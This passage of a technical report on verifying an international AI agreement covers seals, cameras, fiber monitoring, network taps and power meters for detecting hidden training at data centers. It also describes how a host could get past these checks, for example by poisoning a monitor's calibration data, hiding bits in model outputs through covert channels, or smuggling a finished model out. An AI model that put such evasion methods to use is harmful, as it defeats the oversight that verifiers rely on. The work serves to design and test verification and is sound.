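A limit on lit channels would let the host keep its spares installed, as long as they stayed dark. The host would have to give inspectors access to the monitoring ports and account for its filler light. Backup routes would need a special rule, because some operators send the same channels over two fiber pairs at once, and a simple tally would count them twice. The main weakness is that a host with the plugs already in place could light more channels within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

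A traffic limit comes closest to measuring what the agreement is meant to control, and it would let the host install whatever equipment it liked. This limit would also reveal the most about the host's business, because inspectors would need a continuous record of how much data the site sends and receives. If the host decided to break the agreement, all the capacity for a large synchronous run would already be in place. Low-communication training could also stay under the limit if its traffic replaced part of the ordinary traffic.

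Installed equipment is probably the best basis for a limit, with a channel count as a check on the equipment list. If the analyzer shows 17 real channels and the list has 16 plugs, the inspectors have missed a plug. A traffic limit makes more sense at a site that serves so many users that its legitimate equipment could also support synchronous training.

The cap could leave reasonable room for ordinary business. In Cignal AI's session, Cisco estimated that links between training sites carry 14 times as much traffic as a data center's ordinary external connections, and Cignal AI's own range was 5 to 20 times. If those estimates hold, a cap at two or three times a site's ordinary needs would slow conventional synchronous training considerably without affecting the site's customers, but it would not stop low-communication training.

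## Seals, locked enclosures and cameras between visits

The inspectors' count of the example site's fibers could be out of date by the next morning if a technician opens a cabinet, plugs cords into two of the 1,664 empty ports and lights a new pair of fibers. Weekly recounts would catch this, but a full count takes a team of two about 53 hours.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with stored uranium and plutonium. Between visits, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals and cameras to preserve its inspectors' findings. It verified 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*. Using them on fiber equipment under an AI agreement would be new.

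### What a seal depends on

A seal shows whether someone has opened something, but it doesn't stop them. Even a strip of paper can serve as one. A seal needs a unique identity, because otherwise someone could cut it off and attach an identical one. Random marks identify a seal better than a serial number, which is easy to copy.

A seal also needs an enclosure that nobody can open without disturbing the seal. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a handbook of the agency's methods, inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal. For some containers, they use a laser to map tiny cracks and dents to tell whether anyone has cut the metal and welded it again. An ordinary equipment cabinet would be hard to seal securely, since the side panels often lift off and the cable openings may be large enough for a hand.

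Empty conduits have a similar weakness. A crew could dig down between the manhole and the wall, cut into the pipe and feed in a cable, leaving the seals at both ends intact. But the cable would still have to come out indoors, so the seal on the indoor end matters more.

Finally, a well-made seal is of little use if inspectors only glance at it. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, uses the term "use protocol" for everything people do with a seal, including buying, storing and inspecting it, keeping records and training staff.

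### Which seal for which opening

The IAEA has used its metal cap seal since the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire through the container's fastening and snaps a copper cap over the ends. Random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap identify the seal. At a later visit, an inspector examines the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with earlier pictures. The seal is cheap and simple, but the result arrives after the inspector has left. At a data center, inspectors might have to return to recount the fibers behind a suspicious seal.

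The replacement is the field-verifiable passive seal, a coin-sized device of aluminum and polycarbonate with unique patterns etched into its parts. A handheld reader checks it on the spot against reference photos and records who attached it, where and when. The seal needs no tools or batteries, so inspectors could use many of them on things that should stay shut for years, such as plugs in empty conduits and covers over unused line-card slots.

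The COBRA seal has a loop of many plastic fibers instead of a wire. Closing the seal fixes the fiber ends in a random pattern, which an inspector photographs while shining light through the loop. At later visits, inspectors photograph the pattern again and compare the two pictures without removing the seal. This would suit splice closures, which inspectors want to check often but rarely open.

Patch panel doors are harder to seal because the host has legitimate reasons to open them. The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) suits them because it records the time and length of every opening. It sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop about eight times a second. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to prove its identity. The loop can be more than 1,000 meters long, so a single seal could secure a whole row of cabinets, though the log wouldn't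 show which door someone had opened. The seal monitors only its own loop, so monitoring the site's communication fibers takes different equipment.

Manholes flood, so their covers need tougher seals. For underwater containers of spent nuclear fuel, the IAEA replaces one of the lid's bolts with a sealing bolt that contains randomly arranged metal discs. Inspectors read the pattern of discs with ultrasound, and a part inside the bolt breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt. These bolts can last for decades, and a similar one might work in a bolted manhole cover.

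The agency uses adhesive seals for no more than 24 hours. During a count that lasts several days, they could still secure a partly counted cabinet overnight.

If the example site has four patch panel cabinets and one splice closure per cable, it might need these 50 seals:

| Opening | Number | Seal |
|---|---|---|
| Manhole covers | 2 | Sealing bolt |
| Ends of the eight empty conduits | 16 | Field-verifiable |
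| Splice closures | 4 | COBRA |
| Patch panel cabinets | 4 | Electronic |
| Covers over unused multiplexer inputs | 8 | Field-verifiable |
| Covers over the transceivers in use | 16 | Field-verifiable |

The site's routers may have hundreds of empty slots, but a new channel can join a lit pair only through that pair's multiplexer. Eight covers at the multiplexers can therefore replace hundreds of seals on the routers. The 16 transceivers need their own covers because the host could swap in faster ones. No seal would reveal a change in software settings, so inspectors would still count each transceiver at its highest rate.

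At five minutes per seal, checking all 50 would take a little over four hours. The inspectors could then recount only the cabinets with suspicious seals and a few others chosen at random.

### American rules for guarding cable routes

Seals protect openings, but a cable also needs protection along its length. The closest existing practice is probably a set of U.S. rules for cables that carry unencrypted classified information through less secure areas. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), a federal body, issued the current version as Instruction 7003, *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015). STIG Viewer's security checklist *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (June 2026) still applies it.

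The rules emphasize detecting intruders more than keeping them out. Indoors, the standard protection is a steel pipe with welded or glued joints. Installers normally leave an inch of space around the pipe so that an inspector can see every side, and mark it at least every three meters. If they need a box to pull the cable through, they weld or glue its lid shut, or use an approved lock or numbered seal if someone will need to open it later. The rules require hinge pins that can't be removed and forbid boxes with ready-made punch-out holes.

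The first inspection records the route and the position of every box and joint, and later inspectors check that nothing has moved. An AI agreement could copy most of this for the indoor cable between the entrance room and the meet-me room. The rules for boxes would also improve a patch panel cabinet. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for servers as an unsolved engineering problem, but a patch panel is easier to enclose because it produces no heat and so needs no airflow.

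Outdoors, the cable normally runs in a pipe at least a meter underground, with about eight inches of concrete around it where the threat is higher. Manholes need either an alarm or a lock that inspectors can see every day. A cable that inspectors can't see, such as one above a suspended ceiling, needs an alarm that sounds in an office staffed around the clock, and guards must be able to respond within 15 minutes.

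Top-secret cables must be inspected far more often than any treaty inspectorate could manage. In a low-threat area, someone must look over the cable's whole length twice a day, at random times, and carry out a closer technical inspection once a year. A medium-threat area requires four visual inspections a day and four technical inspections a year. The inspectors' names and the inspection times are logged.

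These patrols work because the cable's owner wants to catch an intruder. At a declared AI site, the owner itself might add a cable, so patrols by its own guards would prove little. An article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticizes a similar tendency to reuse domestic nuclear security equipment for treaty monitoring without enough thought, and gives the metal cap seal as an example. The construction rules suit AI sites better than the patrols do, because a pipe with visible joints is easier to check no matter who owns it.

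### How seals did in tests

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years trying to defeat seals, which meant opening and resealing them without detection. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early study by Johnston and Garcia, reports on 94 designs from companies and the U.S. government. The team defeated all of them with simple tools. One practiced person needed 4.3 minutes on average, with times ranging from three seconds to about two hours.

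*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports the same outcome for 198 seals and 289 attacks. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) raises the total to 244 designs and 393 attacks. The median attack took 43 seconds and required $5 of tools and supplies. About 19% of the designs, or roughly 46, had some role in nuclear safeguards. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about a quarter of a second to the attack. Johnston later worked with a team of the same name at Argonne National Laboratory, which still listed seals and nuclear safeguards among its specialties in 2012 (*Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team*).

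The short attack times matter less for an AI agreement, because a host has the building to itself for months and could carry out a two-hour attack as easily as a 43-second one. It matters more whether an inspector would notice the tampering afterward, and the studies offer less evidence on that. The team graded each attack by how careful an inspection it would survive. Johnston and Garcia report in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that for about 15% of the 289, the testers knew of no technology that would reveal the tampering. But sponsors rarely paid for blind tests in which inspectors had to pick out the attacked seals, so the results show that every design had a weakness but not how often a trained inspector would miss the tampering. The results also predate the IAEA's field-verifiable seal.

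Johnston's main recommendation was to use seals better. In the team's experience, there was almost always a cheap way to change the seal or its use protocol that would make tampering much easier to detect, but according to the 2002 study, users almost never made such changes. Inspectors did better if they knew the likely attacks, looked for them and had seen examples of attacked seals. These claims about better detection are the judgments of experienced testers rather than measured improvements.

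An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, and an attacker can hide or erase that evidence. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), Johnston, Warner and colleagues favor "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information and destroy it when someone opens them. An attacker then has no evidence to erase and can't recreate the missing information. EOSS uses a similar principle when it erases its keys if someone breaks into its housing.

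Using several seals also helps. As Los Alamos National Laboratory noted when it announced some of this work, one defeated seal doesn't mean the whole security program has failed. To bring a new cable through one of the example site's empty conduits, the host would normally disturb three seals, one on the manhole cover and one at each end of the conduit. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing each disturbance, they would notice at least one 88% of the time. That chance would be lower if the same trick defeated both conduit seals, which are the same type. Lighting a dark fiber pair that already reaches a port might disturb only the seal on one patch panel cabinet, so those cabinets need the most protection.

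More seals also mean more false alarms. If each of the 50 seals had a 1% chance per year of looking suspicious because of wear or accident, the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be about 40%. An agreement should therefore treat a damaged seal as a reason to recount what is behind it, and allow accusations only if the recount finds a discrepancy.

### Cameras

A camera can show who opened a cabinet and roughly what they did. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras for AI data centers too. In a fiber room, the cameras would point at the cabinet doors and the entrance.

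An ordinary security camera wouldn't be enough because the host could edit the recording. The IAEA's cameras sign each image digitally, using a secret key inside a sealed module. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key could produce a matching signature for an altered image. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, since someone could put a photograph in front of the lens. In 2011 the agency was developing a laser range finder to deal with this kind of tampering.

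The agency's rule is to take pictures often enough to get at least two while someone moves an item. Moving a fiber cord takes about a minute, so a camera in a meet-me room would need to take a picture at least every 30 seconds. One of the agency's older models could store 150,000 images, enough for 52 days at that rate. The newer model can take one per second and respond to a signal from an electronic seal, so it could take pictures more often whenever a door opened. Any camera there would also need its own lamp, because fiber rooms are often dark when nobody is working in them.

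Cameras and door seals would not reveal a change that software made inside an optical circuit switch, so inspectors would still have to count every connection the switch could make.

The inspectorate would probably have to own the cameras and hold the keys, though the host would have doubts about such equipment in its building. The IAEA doesn't normally give individual states detailed information from its equipment, but it makes exceptions case by case if sharing doesn't compromise its ability to reach independent conclusions. Since 2009, an automated system has released certain data to a state only after receiving an encrypted declaration from the state or the facility's operator. Requiring the declaration first would also work well for fiber. If the host had to report a repair before it could see the pictures, it couldn't adjust its report to match them.

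### When a fiber fails at night

At 2 a.m., one of the example site's eight lit pairs stops working, and the site loses an eighth of its outside capacity. Technicians trace the fault to a damaged cord in a sealed patch panel cabinet. The nearest inspector may be a day's travel away, and few hosts would agree to wait that long.

The host therefore needs permission to open the cabinet at once, under conditions that let inspectors check the work later. Nuclear practice supplies some of the parts for such a procedure:

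1. **Notice.** Before opening the door, the host sends the inspectorate a message that identifies the cabinet, the ports and the fault, with the alarm record from the line terminal. The inspectorate's computer acknowledges it automatically, so the technicians don't have to wait for a person to reply.

2. **Recording.** The electronic seal logs the opening and the camera speeds up. A technician photographs the ports before and after the repair and keeps the damaged cord in a numbered bag.

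3. **Resealing.** The technician closes the seal's loop again, and the seal records the time. If the repair destroyed a single-use seal elsewhere, the host replaces it with an electronic one from a stock that the inspectors left on site.

4. **Report.** Within a day, the host lists every connection it changed, without having seen the inspectorate's pictures.

5. **Inspection.** At the next visit, inspectors compare the report with the seal's log and the pictures, then check every port in the cabinet. If the 1,728 ports are spread evenly over four cabinets, this takes about 72 minutes at ten seconds per port.

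The third step has a precedent. The IAEA allows a facility's own staff to attach an EOSS seal as long as IAEA inspectors verify the seal before anyone removes it. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) goes further and proposes that staff also check and remove seals at Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel. Workers there would handle sealed casks almost daily for decades, and sending an inspector to attach, check and remove every seal would be a heavy burden on the agency.

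The inspectors should treat their earlier count of that cabinet as unconfirmed until they have checked it. Replacing a cord takes a few minutes, so if the log shows that the door stayed open for two hours, they should ask why.

### Too many repairs

This procedure has an obvious loophole, because a host could invent faults. If repairs are evenly spaced and the periods don't overlap, the share of the year in which a cabinet is unconfirmed is:

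unconfirmed share = repairs per year × days until inspection ÷ 365

| Repairs per year | Inspection after 7 days | Inspection after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 12 | 23% | 99% |

With monthly repairs and a 30-day wait, the seal would be almost useless. The host could connect a hidden link during one repair, train over it for a few weeks and remove it during another repair just before the inspectors arrived. Frequent repairs could also make the inspectors careless. Johnston and Garcia give the example of police who answer the same false burglar alarm night after night and eventually come late or not at all.

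An agreement could set an annual allowance for emergency openings, based on failure rates at similar sites, and require a prompt visit after any opening beyond it. Inspectors should also visit promptly if a second opening occurs before they have checked the first. For other openings, they could choose at random which repairs to follow up within a day. If they chose one in four, a host that faked a repair every month would have a 97% chance of a surprise visit within a year, while a host that faked only one would have a 25% chance.

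Rearranging the ports would probably help more than any of these rules. Most urgent repairs involve fibers that are in use, and the example site has only 16 of those. If the host moved those fibers into a separate cabinet with a few declared spares, technicians would seldom need to open the cabinets that hold the 1,664 empty ports. After a repair, inspectors would need to check only a few dozen ports, and might be able to do so from photographs.

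Repairing a severed outdoor cable is a bigger job and gives the host a better opportunity to cheat. A crew repairing one of the 864-fiber cables has to rejoin all 72 ribbons, and could divert a pair of fibers to another destination while the splice case is open. An indoor camera wouldn't show this. The agreement could let the crew start immediately but require the host to keep the splice case accessible until an inspector arrives. The inspector could then examine the splices and compare new OTDR traces with those from the first visit before sealing the case.

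## Continuous monitoring of the fibers and their traffic

Inspectors can learn from a seal that someone opened a cabinet, but only at their next visit. An instrument left on the fiber could alert them to a change within minutes, even outdoors, where cabinet seals don't help. Telecommunications companies already use several of these instruments to find faults, but using them to check on the fiber's owner would be new. The instruments that give inspectors more information also require the host to reveal more.

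### Alarms on dark fiber

A light detector on a dark strand reveals the least, because it shows only whether light is present, and the host has already declared that there is none. To install one, a technician splices in a small coupler that diverts 1% of any light to a pair of photodiodes, one for each direction. If a transmitter sends one milliwatt over an 80-kilometer link, 1/250 of it can arrive. The photodiode then receives about 40 nanowatts, which ordinary models can easily measure.

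The example site has 3,440 dark strands, of which 1,712 end at ports. A single pair of photodiodes could monitor all 1,712 if an optical switch connected it to each strand's coupler in turn. At 10 milliseconds per strand, it would check each one about every 17 seconds, which is frequent enough because a link used for training would stay lit for days. The 288 strands that pass straight through the building could have couplers at their splices. The other 1,440 have cut ends, and sealing their trays is probably cheaper than monitoring them.

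A broken detector and a dark fiber both produce no signal. The detector should therefore send a signed "still dark" message every minute or so, and test itself regularly with a small built-in lamp.

The alarm also misses light that never reaches the coupler. If a crew cuts a strand in the manhole and joins the piece without the coupler to a new cable, that piece carries traffic while the coupler stays dark. Couplers therefore belong as close to the outer wall as possible, and monitoring the outdoor stretch requires a different instrument.

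### A permanent OTDR

An OTDR locates a fiber's joints and ends from reflected laser pulses, and carriers often leave one connected to their cables to find breaks quickly. An inspectorate could do the same and compare each new trace with the one from its first visit. At one minute per strand, testing all 3,456 strands at the example site would take about 58 hours, while testing only the 16 lit strands and a dozen dark ones would take about half an hour.

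A crew might cut a strand and splice it to another in ten minutes, so the OTDR could miss the break itself. It would be more likely to record the new joint or a change in the fiber's length. A good splice may not show up, but a splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the signal by about 0.46 decibels, which is much easier to see. A sharp bend also shows up well, especially at the longer wavelengths that operators reserve for testing.

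Temperature changes limit how sensitive the alarm can be. The time light takes to cross a fiber grows by about seven millionths for each degree Celsius of warming. On a 10-kilometer route, a seasonal change of 20 degrees would make the far end appear to move by about 1.4 meters, so an alarm set to one meter would go off every year even if no one had tampered with the fiber. An alarm set to five meters would avoid these false alarms, but a host could divert the strand to another destination and add a coil of spare fiber to bring the length back within the limit. To rule that out, inspectors need to confirm that the strand is still the same physical fiber.

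### Recognizing a fiber by its backscatter

The glass in a fiber has tiny random variations in density, which become permanent when the fiber is drawn and cools. Each variation scatters a little light backward. An ordinary OTDR uses a mixture of wavelengths, so it records only the average of these reflections. With a laser of nearly one wavelength, reflections from neighboring points reinforce or cancel each other depending on the exact spacing of the points, producing a jagged pattern that differs from one piece of fiber to the next. Copying this pattern is impractical because a forger would have to place variations smaller than a wavelength of light.

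One way to read the pattern is to sweep the laser through a range of frequencies. The shortest length of fiber the instrument can then distinguish is:

shortest length = c ÷ (2n × frequency range)

As before, c is the speed of light and n is about 1.47. A 5-terahertz sweep can distinguish points about 20 micrometers apart, so a 10-centimeter piece of fiber has about 5,000 separate points to compare.

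Mistaking one fiber for another should be very rare. If two patterns are unrelated, their correlation (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship) varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of points. Even if noise left only 100 useful points, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and two different fibers would reach a correlation of 0.5 in about three in ten million comparisons.

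Failing to recognize the right fiber is the more likely error, mainly because of temperature. Near 1,550 nanometers, a change of one degree Celsius shifts the pattern by about 1.25 gigahertz, as does stretching the fiber by eight parts per million. With a 5-terahertz sweep, even a 20-degree change shifts the pattern by only 0.5% of the sweep, so software can slide one pattern along the other until they line up. Instruments for longer distances are more sensitive to temperature. One that sends 10-nanosecond pulses covers a band of only about 100 megahertz at a time, so a change of less than a tenth of a degree is enough to scramble the pattern. Repeating the measurement at many laser frequencies can compensate for this, but it takes longer.

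This makes the method most promising indoors, over the last meter or so of each strand before the panel. Successful lab tests on short samples wouldn't establish the error rate for old cable in a working building, so the inspectorate would need its own trial. If it recorded 300 strands and recognized every one when it returned in another season, it could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a survey of all 3,456 strands would still produce about 35 false alarms, while a check of only the 16 lit strands would usually produce none.

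A match shows only that the measured stretch of fiber is the same one as before, not what light it carries or what lies beyond it.

### Listening for digging

The same scattering lets inspectors use a buried cable as a long row of vibration sensors, which is called distributed acoustic sensing. The instrument sends thousands of identical laser pulses a second down one strand. Shaking ground stretches the fiber very slightly, which changes the timing of the returning light waves. A section that lengthens by 0.7 micrometers shifts them by a full wavelength. Each pulse has to return before the next one leaves, so a 20-kilometer cable can carry at most about 5,000 pulses a second. The instrument normally averages over sections of about 10 meters, which is precise enough to send someone to the right manhole.

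An excavator, a manhole cover and a passing truck produce different vibrations, and software can learn to tell them apart. Published accuracies are often above 90%, but they tend to come from staged digging, often on the same cable that supplied the training data. Soil, pavement and the way the cable sits in its conduit affect the signal, so accuracy measured at one site may not apply to another.

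Even very good software could produce too many false alarms. Suppose it detects 95% of secret digging and wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary events. At a site with 5,000 ordinary events a day, it would raise about five false alarms daily. If the host dug secretly once a year, only about one alarm in 1,900 would be genuine. Inspectors could reduce the false alarms by ignoring anything shorter than ten minutes and comparing the rest with the host's work schedule. A growing campus like Mount Pleasant could have real digging nearly every day for years, so inspectors would rely more on the schedule than on the software.

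A cable also picks up little from the far side of the campus, where a host would do best to put a hidden conduit. The inspectorate could bury its own sensing cable around the whole site, so that any new conduit bored into the campus would have to pass under or over it. The host might object that the same cable can be used to track vehicles and footsteps.

### Volume, timing and content

The monitoring described so far covers only the cable and whether it is lit. To learn about the traffic, inspectors need equipment that reads packets (the small units in which networks send data), because a long-distance channel produces the same light whether it is busy or idle. The host's routers already count packets, but inspectors who wanted independent counts would need a network tap, a device that copies or records the traffic on a link.

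| Record | What it can show about training | If the traffic is encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Whether the link carried enough data for synchronous training | Still works |
| Timing | Whether data leaves in regular bursts, as it might after each training step | Works unless the host pads the traffic to a constant rate |
| Content | Whether the declared work accounts for the data | Needs the host's keys |

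Counting traffic volume is the easiest form of monitoring to maintain but the least useful against a careful host, who could run low-communication training without exceeding the site's usual traffic volume.

Timing might be a better signal, because synchronous training repeats the same cycle every few seconds. The host could hide the cycle by spreading each transfer evenly over the step, which a well-designed run might do anyway to avoid leaving chips idle. Decoupled DiLoCo would be harder to spot because it sends a small piece of the model at every step. Scher and Thiergart are also cautious about classifying work by its communication patterns, because training and inference (running a finished model) both divide work among the chips in a server or pod, so traffic at that level may not distinguish them.

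Only the content can show what the data is for. The host won't hand over its users' messages or its model, so the proposals rely on a way to check content without giving it to the inspectors.

### How a network tap would work

Cankaya's research note covers the options in most detail. It describes a tap that computes a hash of the traffic and sends it to the inspectors with a timestamp. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can recover the data from the code. The host keeps the data, and months later the inspectors can pick a hash and require the host to put the matching data into a secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports only whether everything agrees.

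Inspectors need to check only a small part of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. If a hash covers very little data, someone could work out the contents by hashing every likely word and looking for a match. Hashing about 100 packets together prevents this.

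A passive tap is a glass splitter that sends perhaps 5% or 10% of the light to a recorder and lets the rest continue. It can't alter the traffic, and the link keeps working if the recorder fails. An active tap receives all the traffic and retransmits it. Cankaya prefers active taps at the building's edge, because the host could otherwise hide messages in the exact timing or strength of the light. The delay an active tap adds should be small compared with the 10 to 100 milliseconds that a model takes to produce each token.

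The host also has reason to worry, because the inspectors' tap could secretly send out more than hashes. Cankaya proposes letting the host put a passive splitter on the fiber that leaves the tap. The host can then see every bit the inspectors receive and recompute the hashes from its own data. It can also compare the traffic before and after an active tap to make sure the tap hasn't changed the content. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to trust the splitters, which contain no electronics and are much easier to inspect.

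Financial markets offer a precedent. The German stock exchange has installed dozens of taps that record trading traffic with precise timestamps. Regulators rely on records of this kind, and some of the traders whose activity is recorded have a motive to hide what they did. But the exchange owns its building and wants the taps there, whereas the host of an AI site may want them to fail.

### The cost of taps and storage

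Cankaya's cost estimate is for a site with 200,000 GPUs and 60 Tb/s of outside traffic, 100 times what serving text alone would need. Handling that much would take about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each:

300 × $450 + 150 × $5,000 = $885,000

xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add about 0.01% to the cost. In proportion, the example site's 12.8 Tb/s would need about $190,000 of equipment. These prices are for short-range optics, so the taps have to sit on the building side of the line terminals.

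These figures cover only the cost of parts. They leave out engineering, spare units, the physical security that keeps anyone from bypassing the taps, and storage, which could cost far more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs might have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is an upper limit for text, and compression would reduce it considerably.

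Storing all the traffic on links between training sites would be impractical. If the example site sent 12.8 Tb/s of training updates all year, it would produce about 50,000 petabytes, and the drives would cost about €900 million at the same price per petabyte. Cankaya proposes recording random samples on the busiest links inside a data center, and the same approach would suit links between sites. The host couldn't predict which moments the inspectors would record, so it would have to be able to account for all of them. To check a sampled update, the secure facility would repeat part of the training step from a saved copy of the model.

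If both ends of a link are declared sites, taps at each end could also record hashes of the same data. Matching hashes would show that the updates leaving one site arrived unchanged at the other, but not that the training was allowed.

### Encrypted traffic

Cankaya's two accounts differ on whether users' traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the data center. According to the research note, the provider often decrypts it beforehand, so the traffic entering the building may already be readable. The later paper with colleagues assumes that the traffic arrives encrypted and places the tap behind the gateway that decrypts it. The practice probably varies by company, so inspectors would have to find out where decryption happens at each site.

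A tap can hash encrypted data as easily as readable data. If the data is encrypted, though, the host has to store the keys along with it so that the secure facility can decrypt a sample later. The host could hide messages in the keys if it chose them freely. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them from random numbers that both sides contribute to, so that neither controls the result.

The difficult case is hardware that hides the keys even from the data center's operator. Nvidia is moving toward encrypting more of the traffic among its chips this way. If the hardware discards its keys after each session, nobody can decrypt the recorded traffic later, and inspectors can measure only its volume and timing. An agreement might have to forbid such encryption on the tapped links, which would remove a protection that some customers pay for.

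### Hidden messages in permitted traffic

A host could obey every rule about taps and still send secret data through a covert channel hidden in its ordinary traffic. For example, software normally picks a port number more or less at random when it opens a connection, but it could send one bit per connection by choosing 5,000 for "zero" and 5,001 for "one". An active tap can close this channel by replacing the port number with a random one. It can also release packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message. Inspectors who use packet timing to detect training would then have to record it before the tap changes it.

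Cankaya guesses in a research note that about 100 bits per second would remain after such measures, and considers this the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough. The later paper describes one channel that could carry far more. A model's answers can vary slightly when the facility repeats a computation, because chips may round numbers differently. If inspectors tolerate those differences, the host can choose among the acceptable answers to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs at 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second, 400,000 times Cankaya's guess.

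The example site, with half as many chips, could hide 20 megabits per second of traffic. A 4-bit update for a 5-trillion-parameter model is 2.5 terabytes, which would take nearly 12 days to send at that rate, while DiLoCo would need an exchange about every 42 minutes at five seconds per step. The channel is far too slow to train one model across two sites, but fast enough to smuggle out a finished model. At 100 bits per second, sending 2.5 terabytes would take more than 6,000 years.

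The higher figure is a worst case. It assumes that all the chips are serving users and that the host controls every answer, but chips doing secret training produce no answers to hide data in. The gap should also shrink as companies make their models' computations exactly repeatable. DeepSeek has published software that does this, reportedly with little loss of speed.

The host could also send information by faking chip failures and choosing the exact word at which each chip stops answering, but this channel is tiny. Cankaya and colleagues use the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training, about one per 50,000 GPU-hours, which means 96 failures a day for 200,000 GPUs. At 13 bits each, that comes to about 1,200 bits a day. Inspectors would notice a much higher failure rate.

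The design doesn't limit hidden messages coming into a site, because users can send almost anything. This matters little between two declared sites, since anything one receives from the other has to pass through the sender's tap, where hidden outgoing messages are limited. An undeclared site has no tap, so it could freely send updates to a declared site by hiding them in images or video, though the declared site's replies would be slow.

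### A tap covers only its own link

Even if inspectors tap all eight of the example site's lit pairs and the taps work perfectly, a ninth pair running through the drainage pipe could carry 51.2 Tb/s with ordinary equipment. That is about 2.5 million times the capacity of the worst-case covert channel through the taps, so a host that could hide a cable would have little reason to hide bits in its users' answers.

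Cankaya's designs therefore rely on someone else to search for other cables. In Baker and colleagues' version, taps on servers or chips record random samples, and this too works only if someone verifies limits on large transfers by other routes. A tap's records are useful only if inspectors also search conduits, power openings and roofs for such routes. Inspectors also have to check inside the building for a second path around the tap, such as a maintenance network that shares switches with the main one.

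Data can also leak through side channels, such as radio signals from a computer's memory, but these are slow. In laboratory tests, such signals carried about 1,000 bits per second over three meters and 100 bits per second over seven. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the limit for side channels on the order of kilobits per second once a site has added defenses. Inspectors checking for links between sites can therefore ignore these channels and concentrate on finding fiber.

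### What researchers have built since

Cankaya and colleagues had not built the full gateway when they published its design in June 2026. They had simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at a data center's edge runs at 100 gigabits per second. Others have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but these are made for a single owner and lack the arrangements that let two parties who distrust each other share a device.

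The experiments from late 2026 measure electricity instead of traffic. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 GPU hosted by Amodo Design, a company in Sheffield, England, that develops verification technology. In Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the company's head acknowledges a commercial interest in the field. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained a small model, ran it for users or sat idle. Software trained only on recordings of permitted work then had to flag anything else.

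The method caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier studies had instead used examples to teach software to recognize training. According to Kimpson, that software did well on familiar cases, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% on some disguises it hadn't seen.

These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine many readings before raising an alarm.

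*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter designed to detect the regular rhythm of synchronous training hidden in workloads declared as inference. The best disguise in the paper escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. A site with 100,000 chips that used this disguise would do the work of about 52,000 chips.

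The main weakness of fiber monitoring is that it can miss training that needs little communication between sites. Power measurements could help detect this training because the chips still need electricity. The two methods also complement each other because a power meter might reveal training without showing that another site was involved, while an unexplained fiber shows a connection but not its purpose.

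### When a monitor fails

Kimpson distinguishes between loud and silent failures, and the distinction also applies to fiber. When the monitor's examples of permitted work left out idle time, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle, a loud failure that made it useless but was obvious. The failure was silent when a host slipped training into the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold. Adding 18 five-second samples to 340 legitimate ones was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training, and it raised no alarm on permitted work.

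A host could do the same to an acoustic sensor by digging while the software learned the site's normal sounds. So inspectors should supervise any monitor while it learns what is normal, then test it with a known violation that resembles what a cheater would do. In Kimpson's experiment, the blinded monitor still caught undisguised training, so it would have passed an easy test. For a buried cable, digging with a shovel would be a better test than using an excavator.

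A loss of signal is harder to judge, because a power cut and an attack on the monitor look alike from a distance. It is also urgent with active taps, because a failed one can block the host's traffic. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs serving users might earn $100,000 a day, or about $39 million a day for the whole example site, so the host can't leave its traffic blocked. Running a cord around the tap would restore service but create the bypass that the tap is meant to prevent. A second tap on standby would avoid this, and its parts would be cheap compared with the lost revenue. A passive splitter feeding a simple recorder could serve as a last resort.

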